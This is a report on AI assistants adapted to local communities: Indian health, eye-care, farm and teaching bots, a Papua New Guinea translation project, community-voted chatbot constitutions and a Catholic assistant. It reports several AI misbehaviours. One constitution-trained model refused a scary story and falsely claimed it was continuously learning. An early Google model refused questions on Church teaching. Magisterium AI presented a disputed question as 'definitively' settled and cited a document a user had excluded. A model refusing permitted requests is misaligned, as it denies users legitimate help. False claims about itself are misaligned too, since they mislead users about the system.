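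One health worker asked why a woman's periods stop after an injection of Antara, a contraceptive. She could type the question in WhatsApp, say it aloud, or tap one of the questions the bot suggests. The system turns speech into text and translates the Hindi into English. GPT-4 then answers using information retrieved from a collection of doctor-approved documents. The collection began with the seven-part ASHA training module. Khushi Baby tested the bot on 197 common questions and it could not answer 76, so the team added documents and repeated the test.

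If the collection has no answer, the bot says so and sends the question to several nurse-midwives. When at least three have given relevant replies, the bot combines them by majority and sends the result to the health worker. Doctors on the team decide whether to add the new answer to the collection.

Many of the local changes concerned language. Test users found the bot's Hindi "too pure", so the team replaced Microsoft's translation service with GPT-4. The average rating on a sample of 26 answers improved only slightly, from 1.92 to 1.58 on a scale where 1 means very easy to understand. The bot had also been translating "ASHA" as "hope", the word's ordinary Hindi meaning, and transcribing "Antara" as "Anna". The team now gives GPT-4 the question in both Hindi and English, which helps it recover from such errors. In one case, the transcript of a question about a newborn had "mother-in-law"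 (*saas*) instead of "breathing" (*saans*), and the bot guessed that the question was about slow breathing. The team also gave the bot a female persona and a WhatsApp name that means a female friend of ASHAs, out of respect for Indian sensitivities about discussing pregnancy and childcare with men.

Before the field trial, Khushi Baby's field workers asked the bot 374 questions. Of its answers, 273 were accurate and complete, 17 were incomplete, 9 were wrong, and 75 were some form of "I don't know." Three of the nine errors came from the government-approved documents, which contradicted one another on matters such as dosage. Two doctors on the team later gave the bot's answers average accuracy scores of 94% and 85%.

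The trial ran for 107 days in 2024 with 20 health workers and 15 nurse-midwives. The health workers sent 1,761 messages, and when the bot asked whether an answer had helped, 95.7% of replies were yes. But one woman sent 555 of the messages, and well over half of all the messages were taps on questions the bot had suggested, so the logs are a poor guide to what health workers would have asked unprompted. The trial had no comparison group and did not measure anyone's health.

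The fallback to nurse-midwives mostly failed. They agreed to answer only about a fifth of the requests they received. Of the 264 clinical questions the bot could not answer, only 19 ended in a consensus, after an average of 59 hours. By then the health worker had usually found an answer elsewhere. The nurse-midwives also worried about the extra work and being held responsible for what they wrote.

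Health workers liked asking the bot questions that would have embarrassed them in front of a supervisor. One had mixed up two babies' vaccines in a crowded session. The bot told her she could give the missed vaccines the next month, and she was relieved that she did not have to keep going back to the children's homes. Ramjee and colleagues cite this as an example of the bot's value, but it is also a little alarming. Supervisors could not see the conversations, and a supervisor who never hears about a mistake can't check the children or prevent the next one. The researchers and Khushi Baby did monitor the questions during the trial. By 2025 the bot had about 5,000 users, and subject experts received daily logs by email, though probably no one reads all of them closely.

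### Why checking worked better in an eye hospital

CataractBot, which answers patients of an Indian eye hospital before and after cataract surgery, has a similar design, and its human review works. In *CataractBot* (2024), Ramjee, Sachdeva and colleagues describe a system that gives the patient an instant answer from the hospital's approved material, which an expert verifies afterwards. Dennison and colleagues describe doctors reviewing every message before the patient receives it, so the procedure may have changed. According to *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment of an LLM-Powered Expert-in-the-Loop Healthcare Chatbot* (2024), when a doctor corrects an answer, the bot merges the correction with the original and sends the patient the new version. A senior surgeon then chooses which verified answers to add to the approved material.

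In the first trial, with 55 participants, users said they trusted the bot because experts verified its answers. Doctors at the hospital were already answering patients in WhatsApp groups, so the bot made that work easier. Patients expected doctors to be busy and were prepared to wait, but a health worker who is with a family needs the answer at once. ASHABot also gave nurse-midwives a stream of written questions to answer, which they had never had time for.

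PROMPTS has a staffed help desk and receives nearly 12,000 questions a day. A small classifier, trained on about 100,000 hand-labelled messages, scores each question for urgency. The language model handles around 80% of the questions, and staff take the medical and urgent ones. When the service added Hausa, help-desk experts reviewed the model's Hausa answers until the developers trusted them.

### FarmerChat and the words farmers use

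FarmerChat's users often ask questions while standing in a field, and most would rather speak than type, so the app must first transcribe their speech correctly. If the speech recogniser writes "mushroom" when a farmer said *masoor* (red lentil), the answer will be about the wrong crop. Names of crops, pests and diseases, along with units and numbers, make up about 20% of the vocabulary farmers use with the app. The team fine-tuned a Llama 3 model to pick out these terms, and scores each new speech recogniser on them as well as on ordinary word error rate. The test recordings come from FarmerChat's own users, much as Te Hiku's came from its own community.

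The system then searches its collection of documents, which includes transcripts of the thousands of farmer-made videos that the organisation behind FarmerChat has shared since 2008. The collection is in English because retrieval in languages with little data is prone to serious errors. A farmer's spoken advice is therefore translated into English by machine and corrected by people before it reaches another farmer in the second farmer's language. Experts keep the documents in line with the rules of each region's agriculture department. A language model writes the answer and a second model checks it, but Dennison and colleagues describe no human review of individual answers.

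For farmers in Bihar who speak Bhojpuri, the team and local experts compiled a glossary of Bhojpuri words used in place of Hindi ones. The software swaps in the Hindi words before it processes a question, which is far cheaper than training a Bhojpuri model. Other languages are harder to support. In 2025 the models could write Kikuyu, a Kenyan language, but the team had no speech recogniser for it. Most models that year did not support Oromo, which farmers speak in one of the two Ethiopian zones where FarmerChat works. A team member said that words used only within a small area are almost impossible for a large application to handle, at least for now.

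VetBot's developers gave up on accommodating dialect sooner. They first added dialect words for terms such as "fever" to the system prompt, but the list kept growing, so they eventually asked farmers to use standard Tamil. The farmers had no veto like the one Te Hiku used when it held back a better-scoring model over the spelling of one dialect sound.

There is little evidence that farm assistants improve farming. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports on five pilot services in Kenya and Bihar with broadly similar designs. A study of 800 farmers found a net promoter score of about 60, meaning the share of enthusiastic users exceeded the share of lukewarm or unhappy ones by 60 percentage points. This score indicates high satisfaction but does not measure yields or income, and it was reported by the initiative that ran the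 pilots. Independent testing of FarmerChat has also been difficult. *AgroAskAI* (2025), a paper about another farm-advice system, reports that outsiders had to upload their own content or join a registered team before they could use FarmerChat.

### Lesson plans and the official version of local practice

Shiksha Copilot drafts lesson plans for Indian schoolteachers. GPT-4 wrote good plans in English but performed poorly in Kannada, the main language of Karnataka. Sarvam 2B, an Indian model, wrote fluent Kannada but weaker lessons, so the developers had GPT-4 write each plan and Sarvam translate it. GPT-4 also tended to use Western examples, such as Caesar salad in a lesson on nutrients, so the developers now specify Indian ones in the prompt. Local experts divided Karnataka into northern, southern and coastal regions with different food, dialects and plants. Each plan offers examples from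 several regions for the teacher to choose from.

Teachers check about 4,800 plans per state, 800 for each of six grades, and must check them again whenever the curriculum changes. One of the project's experts doubted that this could continue as the tool spreads. Teachers also refused to consider any plan, however good, that did not follow the state's required format, because they submit the plans to their supervisors as official records.

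In all these projects, "local practice" largely means what the local authorities approve. Shiksha Copilot follows the state curriculum, FarmerChat the agriculture department and ASHABot the government's health guidelines. This makes sense because officials can be held to account, and a health worker who contradicted the guidelines would be in trouble. PROMPTS signs agreements with county governments and uses the county's name, which helps mothers to trust it. But an official standard isn't the same as a community's own values. Health workers asked ASHABot whether there should be child marriage, and what a woman should do after a fight with her husband. A doctor, an official and a village elder might answer these differently, but only the doctors and officials choose ASHABot's documents. Many people would be glad of that on child marriage, but a farmer who disagrees with the agriculture department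 about pesticides may be less pleased that FarmerChat follows its advice.

### Safeguards and reproductive health

Health workers have to talk about sex, contraception and infection, which a cautious commercial model might refuse to discuss. ASHABot's users asked about HIV in pregnancy and contraceptive injections, and one said the bot was better than a male doctor for questions about discharge and itching. The safeguards that Dennison and colleagues describe were mainly restrictions that the general models lacked.

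The clearest case concerns the sex of an unborn child. Parents in many countries routinely ask for it, but India forbids anyone to reveal it during pregnancy, so ASHABot's developers instructed it to reject such questions. This kind of rule needs careful wording because families also ask health workers about Lado, a Rajasthan scheme that pays parents of baby girls, and a filter triggered by any mention of a baby's sex would block those questions too. ASHABot did fail to answer questions about Lado at first, but that was because nobody had added the scheme to its documents.

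One developer in the health projects warned that built-in safeguards can fail in languages other than English. People with bad intentions can exploit these failures, and ordinary users can encounter them by accident, for example when someone hints at suicide through a local metaphor that the model doesn't recognise. PROMPTS addressed this partly by training its model on a public set of adversarial prompts. It also built its own classifier, because mothers mix languages within a message and ready-made classifiers consistently failed on such messages. None of the eight teams addressed biases of caste and identity, because they lacked time and money. This is a serious omission, since the systems are meant to suit local society and caste is part of it.

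### Vavanagi, built by Hula speakers

About 10,000 people on the coast of Papua New Guinea speak Hula, or Vula'a. They run a WhatsApp community with groups for canoe racing, church, history and language. Members of the language group were discussing a long-running Bible translation and wondered whether AI could speed it up. They would first need a collection of sentences in both English and Hula. A member who had a technical background but was not a web developer built a website to gather them, using AI coding assistants to write much of the code he could not write himself. *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) describes the result.

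An administrator loads English sentences, and members translate them in writing or add a recording. Four reviewers, who also administer the WhatsApp language group, check each translation for clarity and cultural fit. If they find a problem, they leave a comment and someone submits a better version. By early 2026, 77 translators had produced 12,124 sentence pairs, and reviewers had approved 91% of the sentences on the first attempt. Mint's *AI often leaves out minority languages*, an article from The Conversation to which Olewale contributed, reported over 80 users in September 2026.

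Community members in the cities, who have more money and use less Hula, each put 10 to 100 kina into a prize pool that pays translators, mostly in the village, 0.10 kina a sentence. At that rate, the whole collection would have cost about 1,200 kina. The technology cost less than 20 US dollars, including the web address.

Olewale and colleagues propose a scale of community involvement, from level 1, where outsiders consult the community, to level 5, where the community starts the project, designs it, runs it and controls the data. They place Vavanagi at level 5. They are rating their own project on their own scale, and two of the three authors work at the University of Melbourne, but who began the project and who reviews the translations support the rating. ASHABot would probably be at level 2, since health workers supply questions and feedback while Khushi Baby and the researchers plan and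 run the system.

Vavanagi is not yet an assistant. It collects data for a translation model and a speech recogniser that the community hopes to train later, so the team hasn't had to choose a base model, pay to run one, or answer for a harmful mistake. The sentences are translated from English and have a median length of eight words, which limits how much of Hula life they can record. Elders who rarely write Hula still find it hard to take part, so the team plans to let them speak their translations for younger people to write down.

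### How much control each kind of project gives

A health worker who dislikes ASHABot's answers can complain or stop using it, but she can't change the documents it draws on, and neither she nor Khushi Baby controls GPT-4 or WhatsApp. The teams reduce their dependence on any one supplier by building systems that let them replace one model with another. The PROMPTS team went further and trained its own model, but commercial models eventually outperformed it in Swahili. The developer did not regret the effort, because waiting a year for better commercial models would have left hundreds of thousands of mothers without answers. Still, a team in this position has to choose between a model it controls and one that answers mothers better.

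Hula speakers control much more. They decide what to translate, which translations are right and who may have the data. They are vulnerable because their data is stored on Firebase, a Google service, and Google could cut off access. A community that keeps copies of its exports could move elsewhere, though. They have also relied on commercial AI tools to write the software, but the website would keep running if they lost those tools.

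Not every community should copy Vavanagi. A WhatsApp group can supply all the expertise that project needs, because Hula speakers are the best judges of a Hula sentence, but the same group couldn't safely decide the dose of a medicine. Medical AI assistants need doctors, who usually come from outside the village, and whoever appoints the doctors will have a good deal of power over the answers.

Researchers built Tulun, a translation tool in Timor-Leste, with the local health organisation Maluk Timor to translate training material into Tetun, a language with just over a million speakers. According to Mint, the staff keep their own list of approved terms and phrases, and AI models adapt each translation to it. This is a sensible division of work, because the staff know both the medicine and the language and can correct a word without asking a developer. The underlying models still belong to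 somebody else. The same will be true of a Hula translator unless the community trains a model from scratch, and twelve thousand short sentences are very little to train one on.

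## Model rules written and voted on by communities

A group that wants its own general chatbot has to agree on how the chatbot should behave when someone asks about politics, illness or the police, whereas Hula speakers only have to agree on what makes a good Hula sentence. The group can let its members propose rules and vote on them. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang founded the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) in late 2022 to bring public input into AI. CIP has tried this method twice, first with a sample of the American public and then with small communities.

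### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 CIP and Anthropic asked 1,002 American adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, report that the sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the survey company's tools didn't allow it. They accepted only people who had read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, since pilots without this filter had attracted too much spam.

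Participants used a modified version of Polis, an open-source tool best known from Taiwan, where the government used it to consult the public about regulating Uber. Polis shows participants one short statement at a time, and they vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass". After 30 votes, participants could add their own statements. The researchers had written 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on the constitution Anthropic already used for its Claude models. In pilots without example statements, people were confused and proposed rules unrelated to a chatbot's behaviour.

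Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant, which left 275 statements. Some removals required judgement, such as dropping "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot could not report anything.

The researchers then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when every opinion group tends to agree. Polis's method found two groups. (The paper gives them 708 and 386 members, a total of 1,094 rather than 1,002, and doesn't explain the difference.) No cut-off was obviously right, so the researchers counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and took the 95 best-scoring public statements, which put the cut-off at 0.723. This made the two constitutions easy to compare, but it also meant that the number of ideas in the company's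 constitution determined how many public statements were included.

The researchers merged similar statements, then reworded each one as an instruction for training. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished constitution had 75 principles. Anthropic trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's own "Standard" constitution, using the same data, settings and number of training steps for both.

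The participants mostly agreed with one another. Huang and colleagues measured division on each statement as

1 − |share who agreed − share who disagreed|,

which is 0 when everyone votes the same way and 1 when the vote splits evenly. The median was 0.25, equivalent to a vote of about 87 to 13 if nobody passes. But the process also left out the questions on which people disagreed most. One statement asked the AI to put the common good before individual rights, and another asked it to put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the groups, so the constitution has no rule on the matter. A model still has to say something when a user asks about it, and what it says then comes from the rest of its training.

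### What the vote changed in the model

The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The two models scored almost the same on general ability. The table also includes Claude Instant 1.2, a commercial model from Anthropic with the same architecture.

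| | Public | Standard | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 | 0 |

Elo scores come from people who compared two models' answers and picked the one they preferred. A 22-point gap means raters would prefer the Standard model about 53 times in 100. The one measurable difference in the table is therefore small, and it favours the company's constitution.

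The Public model showed less bias than the Standard model in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on a stereotype when a question gives too little information to answer. The drop was comparatively large for disability, which Huang and colleagues suggest is explained by the principle on accessibility. A simpler explanation for the general improvement may be that the public asked for a model that doesn't state things without good grounds. Such a model should do well when the right answer is that nobody can tell. Anthropic trained only one model on each constitution, so it is hard to know how much the scores would vary between training runs.

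A second test compared the models' answers with those of Americans in opinion surveys. Americans wrote the Public model's constitution, but its answers matched those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, two to three percentage points less well than the Standard model's did. This may be because the Public model more often declined to give an opinion. People with political opinions of their own can reasonably want a chatbot that stays out of politics.

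In some answers, the Public model applied a short principle literally. The public had voted for a principle favoring the "least scary" response, and the model refused to tell a very scary story about death, while the Standard model told one. The public had also voted to favor answers that indicate learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model said that it was continuously learning and improving, while the Standard model correctly said that its knowledge came from its initial training. The public's constitution also has several principles about truthfulness, but it doesn't rank its principles, so the model had to resolve the conflict itself and gave a false answer. The researchers chose prompts to bring out differences between the models, so these examples don't show how common such answers are.

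Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and test constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a particular principle. A vote may therefore produce a popular rule that has little effect on the model.

### From the American public to small communities

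When the experiment ended, CIP hoped that communities would use similar techniques to train models that suited their own cultures. Few communities have the access and skill needed to train a model, so CIP built a less demanding version called Community Models. CIP published its account of the work on 18 November 2025.

According to CIP's *Community Models*, members meet on a website that uses Polis, where they propose principles and vote on one another's. The software selects the principles with high group-aware consensus and puts them into a constitution. Every time a user asks a question, the AI goes through four steps:

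1. It analyses the question against the constitution.
2. It drafts an answer.
3. It evaluates the draft against the principles.
4. It refines the draft and shows the user the result.

Suppose a man on parole asks what to do after an arrest for drunk driving, and under his community's constitution, the AI should recommend contacting a lawyer before a parole officer. The analysis should identify that principle. If the draft still advises him to call his parole officer immediately, the evaluation should identify the conflict, and the final answer should advise him to contact a lawyer first.

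The process CIP describes steers the model at run time without retraining it, although Siddarth, in an interview with the podcast Computer Says Maybe, spoke of communities fine-tuning their own models. A community can therefore amend its constitution and see the effect in the next answer, and it can move the text to a better model when one comes out. Like any check on answers, the four steps add delay and cost. The same AI also writes and judges the draft, so bad advice about parole that gets into the draft may also pass the check.

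### How group-aware consensus chooses

Polis has to find the opinion groups before it can score anything. According to *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026), the software estimates the votes that people didn't cast, places participants on a flat map so that people who vote alike are close together, and divides the map into clusters. Participants don't declare a group, and the groups need not correspond to age, sex or religion.

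The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, part of the Polis documentation, gives the formula under a slightly different name. For each group, the software estimates the chance that a random member agrees with the statement:

P = (number who agreed + 1) ÷ (number who voted + 2)

It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half for a group that hasn't voted yet, and they have less effect as the group casts more votes.

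In an invented example, a community has one opinion group of 60 people and another of 40, and everyone votes. The first statement has the support of 95% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller, which is 57 plus 8 people, or a 65% majority. Its score is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. The second statement has the support of 70% of each group, so it scores 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. (With the added 1 and 2, the scores are 0.20 and 0.48.) A statement with 60% support in each group would have a smaller majority than the first statement but would still rank above it, with a score of 0.36.

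The method favours rules that most people in every group can accept and suppresses rules that one group wants and another opposes. A small group can block a rule by uniting against it, even when everyone else is in favour. The method probably also works against rules that outsiders don't understand, because a pass counts as a vote but not as agreement. This is a good reason to hold the vote inside a community. Unlike people on parole, most Americans would have no opinion on whether a chatbot should mention lawyers before parole officers.

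*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, objects that the collective process is a kind of majority rule. This is too strong for the selection step, where, with two groups and a cut-off of 0.723, a principle needed at least 72.3% support in each group, or 85% in each if support was equal. The objection holds for a minority whose members are scattered among the groups. If one member in ten is deaf and the deaf members don't form their own group, the formula counts them as ordinary dissenters and the others can outvote them.

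Multiplying the groups' approval rates also has some odd effects. Blair and colleagues consider groups that make up 70% and 30% of the participants and a statement that 60% of everyone approves. The score is highest, at about 0.43, when the whole smaller group approves and only 43% of the larger one does. If 60% of each group approves, the score is 0.36. Remesh, another deliberation platform, uses the lowest approval rate in any group instead of the product, and would score the even split higher than the uneven one.

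The number of groups also affects a statement's score. Polis reports between two and five groups, according to *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations. A statement with 70% support in every group scores 0.49 with two groups but 0.17 with five. If a community keeps the same cut-off, its rules become harder to pass when the software finds more groups.

These groups are also less reliable than they look in a report. Gelauff found that the votes alone aren't enough to reproduce the clusters that Polis exports, partly because each round of calculation starts from the result of the previous one. Participants in his data had access to less than half of the statements. In the American experiment, people cast 34 votes on average, though 275 statements remained after moderation. Gelauff advises organisers to do their own analysis once voting has closed. Blair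 and colleagues would drop the fixed groups. For each statement, they measure support among both the supporters and the opponents of every other statement, then average the results. In their tests, this approach handled missing votes better than Polis's did.

Vagueness doesn't seem to help a statement win support across groups. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) compared the ambiguity of statements with this support in four Polis datasets and found no significant association in any of them. But broad support doesn't prove that a statement is useful. The American constitution includes "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", which gives a model almost no guidance.

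Other methods would give minorities a share of the rules instead of a veto. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) proposes a selection method that guarantees a form of proportional representation and promotes diversity. Participants may prefer this. Gelauff cites a randomised trial in which people felt better represented by a summary from a method based on voting theory than by one from Polis. But proportionality is a problem for a chatbot's constitution, because two groups that disagree about individual liberty would each get their own principle into the text, and the model would have to choose between them for every answer.

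### The three trials

CIP tried Community Models with a range of groups and describes three of them in its post.

The first was a group of Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy. They wanted a model fluent in Sinhala, Tamil and English that could explain what AI policy would mean for different parts of Sri Lankan society. Their constitution emphasised knowledge of local government, data protection in line with Sri Lankan law, and explanations that use local examples.

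The second was a collective of Nigerian influencers who post on platforms such as Instagram and TikTok. They asked for help with privacy, misinformation and cultural respect. Their assistant was supposed to warn them when a post might be unethical, respect Nigeria's different religious and cultural norms, and suggest solutions from within the community before outside ones.

The Second Life Project, which supports people leaving long imprisonment, had the most specific needs. Its members' therapists work for parole departments and can tell parole agents what members say, so members wanted somewhere safe to ask questions. The group's entry in the *Community Model Library*, CIP's public list of these chatbots, also mentions extreme isolation, the lack of human touch, and the wish to ask, without offending anyone, about pronouns and gender, which people seldom discussed when members went to prison.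 The group had tried two prompts on Claude and ChatGPT, including one from a person on life parole in San Francisco with a drunk-driving charge. It found the answers "boiler plate", much like what the parole department already told people.

Its constitution told the AI always to put legal counsel before contact with a parole officer. This is a good rule for a chatbot because it is short and easy to check, and a general assistant might give the opposite advice. CIP says an outside panel of experts would have been unlikely to think of it. That seems doubtful, since a defence lawyer would probably suggest it at once, and CIP doesn't report asking one. The same rule appears in the statement of goals in the library, which refers to members as "they", so an organiser may already have known the rule and the vote may only have confirmed it.

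CIP doesn't report how many people voted in the three trials, what share of the proposed principles passed, or whether the finished chatbots followed their constitutions. The trials show that groups without technical training can complete the process, but not whether the chatbots' answers got better.

### Why members hardly used the chatbots

All three groups finished their constitutions and had working chatbots, but CIP reported that members then used the chatbots little.

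CIP's main explanation is that it chose the wrong kind of product. A personal chatbot serves one person at a time, and anyone who wants different answers can ask ChatGPT for them. CIP adds that people easily agree on values such as fairness but find it much harder to say where current models fail them. It also says that most people use AI alone and that CIP had no good plan for distributing the chatbots. It concludes that communities should govern systems that individuals can't adjust for themselves, such as AI tutors in a school district, triage in a hospital or legal tools in a state court.

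The claim about prompting is only partly convincing. Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, told Computer Says Maybe that people differ greatly in their ability to prompt, and she expected a divide between those who can and those who can't. People who have spent decades in prison are probably among the less practised, so a ready-made assistant should have helped them most. The two prompts that Second Life tried explained the person's situation clearly and still got standard advice. Members can add the rule about lawyers to a prompt in one sentence, but only if they already know it.

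The quality of the chatbots may explain more. The journalists wanted fluent Sinhala and Tamil, but a constitution can't make a model fluent in a language it handles badly. They also needed answers that fitted Sri Lankan law, which requires a collection of legal documents, and CIP's account of the framework doesn't mention one. CIP says a community's model can feel less useful than ChatGPT, but it published no side-by-side test, so the problem could have been the base model, the slower four-step process, or a constitution too general to change much.

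Access may also have limited use of the chatbots, since people had to remember to visit CIP's website to find them. ASHABot, which was backed by a local charity, reached Indian health workers on WhatsApp and answered questions that came up in their work. The comparison suggests that people will use an adapted assistant under the right conditions, but it doesn't separate the effects of WhatsApp, the charity and the job. Second Life's members may also have stayed away because they weren't sure who could read what they typed, though CIP doesn't address this.

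Inexperience with AI is a weaker explanation. Raman (2024), in *Empowering Community-Driven Determination of Values for Language Models*, argues that people who don't know the technology contribute less when researchers ask them to help shape it. This could explain why some groups wrote abstract principles, but not why journalists who cover technology policy or influencers who work online would ignore a chatbot once they had it.

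The chatbot could also be valuable despite low use. Few people on parole face a drunk-driving charge in a given month, and someone who does might need the chatbot only once. Judging whether it was worth building would require knowing what people asked and what they did next.

The best way to choose between these explanations would be to change one thing at a time. CIP could give members their constitution as a prompt for a leading commercial model and see whether they use that, or it could put the same chatbot on WhatsApp. It could also ask members to judge answers produced with and without the constitution, without knowing which is which. CIP similarly recommends that anyone using the method start with prompts that existing models get wrong and show the difference on those.

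CIP says that collective governance was most useful in institutions "in our experiments", but the three trials it describes all tested personal chatbots, and it reports none in a school, hospital or court. The argument is still reasonable, because a pupil can't rewrite the instructions of a school's AI tutor, and a vote among families could give them influence they would otherwise lack. However, CIP was able to learn that its chatbots had failed because members were free to ignore them. Pupils can't easily stop using a school's tutor, so the school would need another way to find out if it was failing.

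### Use since November 2025

CIP released the code, so any group can run the process on its own machines without relying on CIP to keep the website going. It is unclear whether any group has done so. In November 2026 CIP's *Community Model Library* listed 22 models. Besides those from the three trial groups, they included models from a network of Moroccan entrepreneurs and an institute working on AI governance for Africa, an experiment from a university class in spring 2025, and chatbots based on quotations from the film directors Werner Herzog and David Lynch. In the podcast interview, Siddarth also mentioned a grandmothers' collective and an AI society in Bhutan. The library doesn't date its models or give usage figures, so readers can't tell from it whether anyone uses the chatbots or which groups came after the post.

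Interest from outside has been modest. One reader commented under CIP's post that the approach was helpful for thinking about how schools with different rules could adapt and audit their AI, and linked to a project on mathematics teaching. The comment doesn't show that anyone has used the approach. CIP's later posts are mostly about other work, such as global surveys of what people want from AI. In October 2026 it described a test of how AI models handle free expression, built with input from 2,200 people in the United States, Britain and India. A test like this avoids the problem the community chatbots had, because people can apply it to models that already have users.

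## Religious assistants built on a tradition's own texts

CIP's groups had to write their rules before a chatbot could follow them. An old religion already has centuries of rules, commentary and argument, and some of its texts contradict others. Anyone who builds an assistant for it has to decide which texts to include and which should take precedence when they conflict. The Catholic Church has an authority for settling such questions, the magisterium, a word for both the teaching office of the pope and the bishops and what they teach.

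Magisterium AI is named after the Catholic Church's teaching authority, but a private company runs it. Matthew Harvey Sanders, a convert who had worked for the Archdiocese of Toronto, launched it in July 2023 through his for-profit firm, Longbeard. People use it far more than they used CIP's community chatbots. *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* (Ang, 2025) cites company figures of about 510,000 users and 2.06 million prompts by late April 2025, roughly four prompts per user. Only 353 people had paid accounts.

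### From a question to a cited answer

Magisterium AI retrieves texts from Longbeard's own collection, and a general language model uses them to write each answer with references. The collection had around 600 documents at launch and 26,323 by April 2025. The mid-2026 Forbes Croatia article *Ovaj startup razvija katoličku verziju ChatGPT-a* gives the figure as more than 32,000. Longbeard also uses robots to scan the libraries of pontifical institutions in Rome.

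Sanders had expected questions about doctrine, but in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What is Catholic AI?*, he recalls that users soon began to describe their own lives and ask what the Church would say to them. The early system answered these questions badly, and Longbeard considered shutting it down but decided that people would only go back to ChatGPT. The company then added large numbers of papal homilies and short public addresses, in which popes apply difficult theology to ordinary life. Sanders says this made a huge difference, though he gives no measurements. The idea is a good one because the added texts give the model examples of how to apply principles, as well as the principles themselves.

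The references let a reader check an answer, but the reader also needs to know how much authority each text has, and companies' descriptions of the tool don't always make that clear. The *Magisterium AI FAQ* from Hallow, a Catholic prayer app that includes the assistant, lists the writings of saints among documents that fall within the magisterium. Ang puts saints and theologians in a separate category of scholarly works. A user who trusts the FAQ could mistake a saint's opinion for official teaching.

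### When the texts are silent or disagree

Magisterium AI may give a confident explanation even when its collection doesn't settle the question. Ang asked it who can ordain priests. Under canon law, only bishops can, but in 1400 Pope Boniface IX authorised the abbot of St Osyth in Essex, who was not a bishop, to do so. The assistant explained that popes made such exceptions to meet the needs of monasteries. Ang found this plausible, but the assistant cited only the Code of Canon Law, which doesn't support it. The model probably drew the explanation from its general training, so a reader couldn't trace it to a source.

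Magisterium AI failed differently when someone asked why the Holy Spirit had to come after Jesus's Ascension. It cited three official texts in a seven-paragraph answer that Ang considered vague. He preferred a two-paragraph explanation on the website Catholic Answers, which cited the relevant passage of the Letter to the Hebrews. Official documents don't discuss every theological question, and citing documents about something else doesn't help.

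When texts disagree, the assistant often tries to reconcile them. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas defended the death penalty, but the current Catechism calls it inadmissible. Magisterium AI answered that doctrine had developed and that modern states have other ways to protect the public. This is the Church's account, so it is a fair answer from a Catholic assistant, though a critic might call the change a reversal.

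Ang proposes three rules for ranking sources, and they can conflict:

- **Recency.** The 1983 Code of Canon Law replaces the 1917 Code, and the revised paragraph on the death penalty replaces the old one.
- **Authority.** Aquinas usually deserves more weight than lesser theologians who came after him.
- **Form.** A text can be important and still express its point in words that nobody should repeat without explanation.

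The third rule comes from an early mistake. When a user asked why women can't be priests, the assistant quoted a passage attributed to Aquinas that says women are in a "state of subjection". After Longbeard fixed this, the assistant answered from a papal letter and the Catechism. But fixing one answer doesn't give the software a general method for ranking texts, and Ang leaves that problem to the developers.

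According to the Second Vatican Council, the weight of a pope's ordinary teaching depends on the kind of document, how often he repeats the doctrine and how he expresses it. Labelling each document as official or unofficial therefore wouldn't be enough for a model to judge a teaching's weight. The model also needs the surrounding history, because a search engine can find one strongly worded passage without showing whether the pope ever repeated it.

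The most serious complaint is that the assistant presents one side of an ongoing dispute as settled. In a column in the National Catholic Reporter, a critic describes asking it three times what the Church teaches about women deacons. The assistant drew on two articles from a conservative academic journal and concluded that the Church "definitively" teaches that women cannot be ordained as deacons. The critic objects that the Church was still discussing the question. The word "definitively" makes the mistake worse because in Catholic theology it marks a teaching that the faithful must hold as final. The critic takes a side in this dispute, but a journal article can't settle a question for the Church. On some other subjects, such as homosexuality, the critic found that the assistant stated official teaching plainly.

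The critic suspects that the programmers choose documents they like. A less deliberate explanation is that the collection depends on what Longbeard has managed to scan and license. Ang reports that an academic worried it would favor modern documents because many older Latin texts were missing. Either way, the choice of texts can favor one faction even when every quotation is accurate.

Users can only partly correct for this. Ang found that he could restrict an answer to one document by naming it in the question, but he couldn't exclude one. He told the assistant to ignore *Fiducia Supplicans*, a disputed 2023 Vatican declaration that allows priests to bless same-sex couples, but the assistant cited it anyway. Naming the document in his request may have helped the search find it. A filter that removes documents before the search would be more reliable than an instruction to the model.

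Sanders says Catholic thought is so consistent that developers could perhaps turn it into formal rules and check each answer against them. This might work for questions such as who may hear a confession, but it would soon run into disputed ones, such as whether women can be deacons. It would be harder still in a religion that accepts several answers. Sunni Islam has four main schools of law, and an assistant that merged them into one ruling would misrepresent all four. It would do better to ask which school the user follows, or to give each school's ruling under its own name.

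### The model that writes the answers

Longbeard has changed base models several times. Sanders says the company started with OpenAI's models, then tried an early Google model that refused to answer some questions about Church teaching. By his account, it later used Anthropic's Claude and then Google's Gemini. At the time of the podcast it used an open-weight model he called "OSS", presumably OpenAI's gpt-oss. Forbes Croatia names Gemini and GPT as the base models in mid-2026, so the company may have switched again or may use several models.

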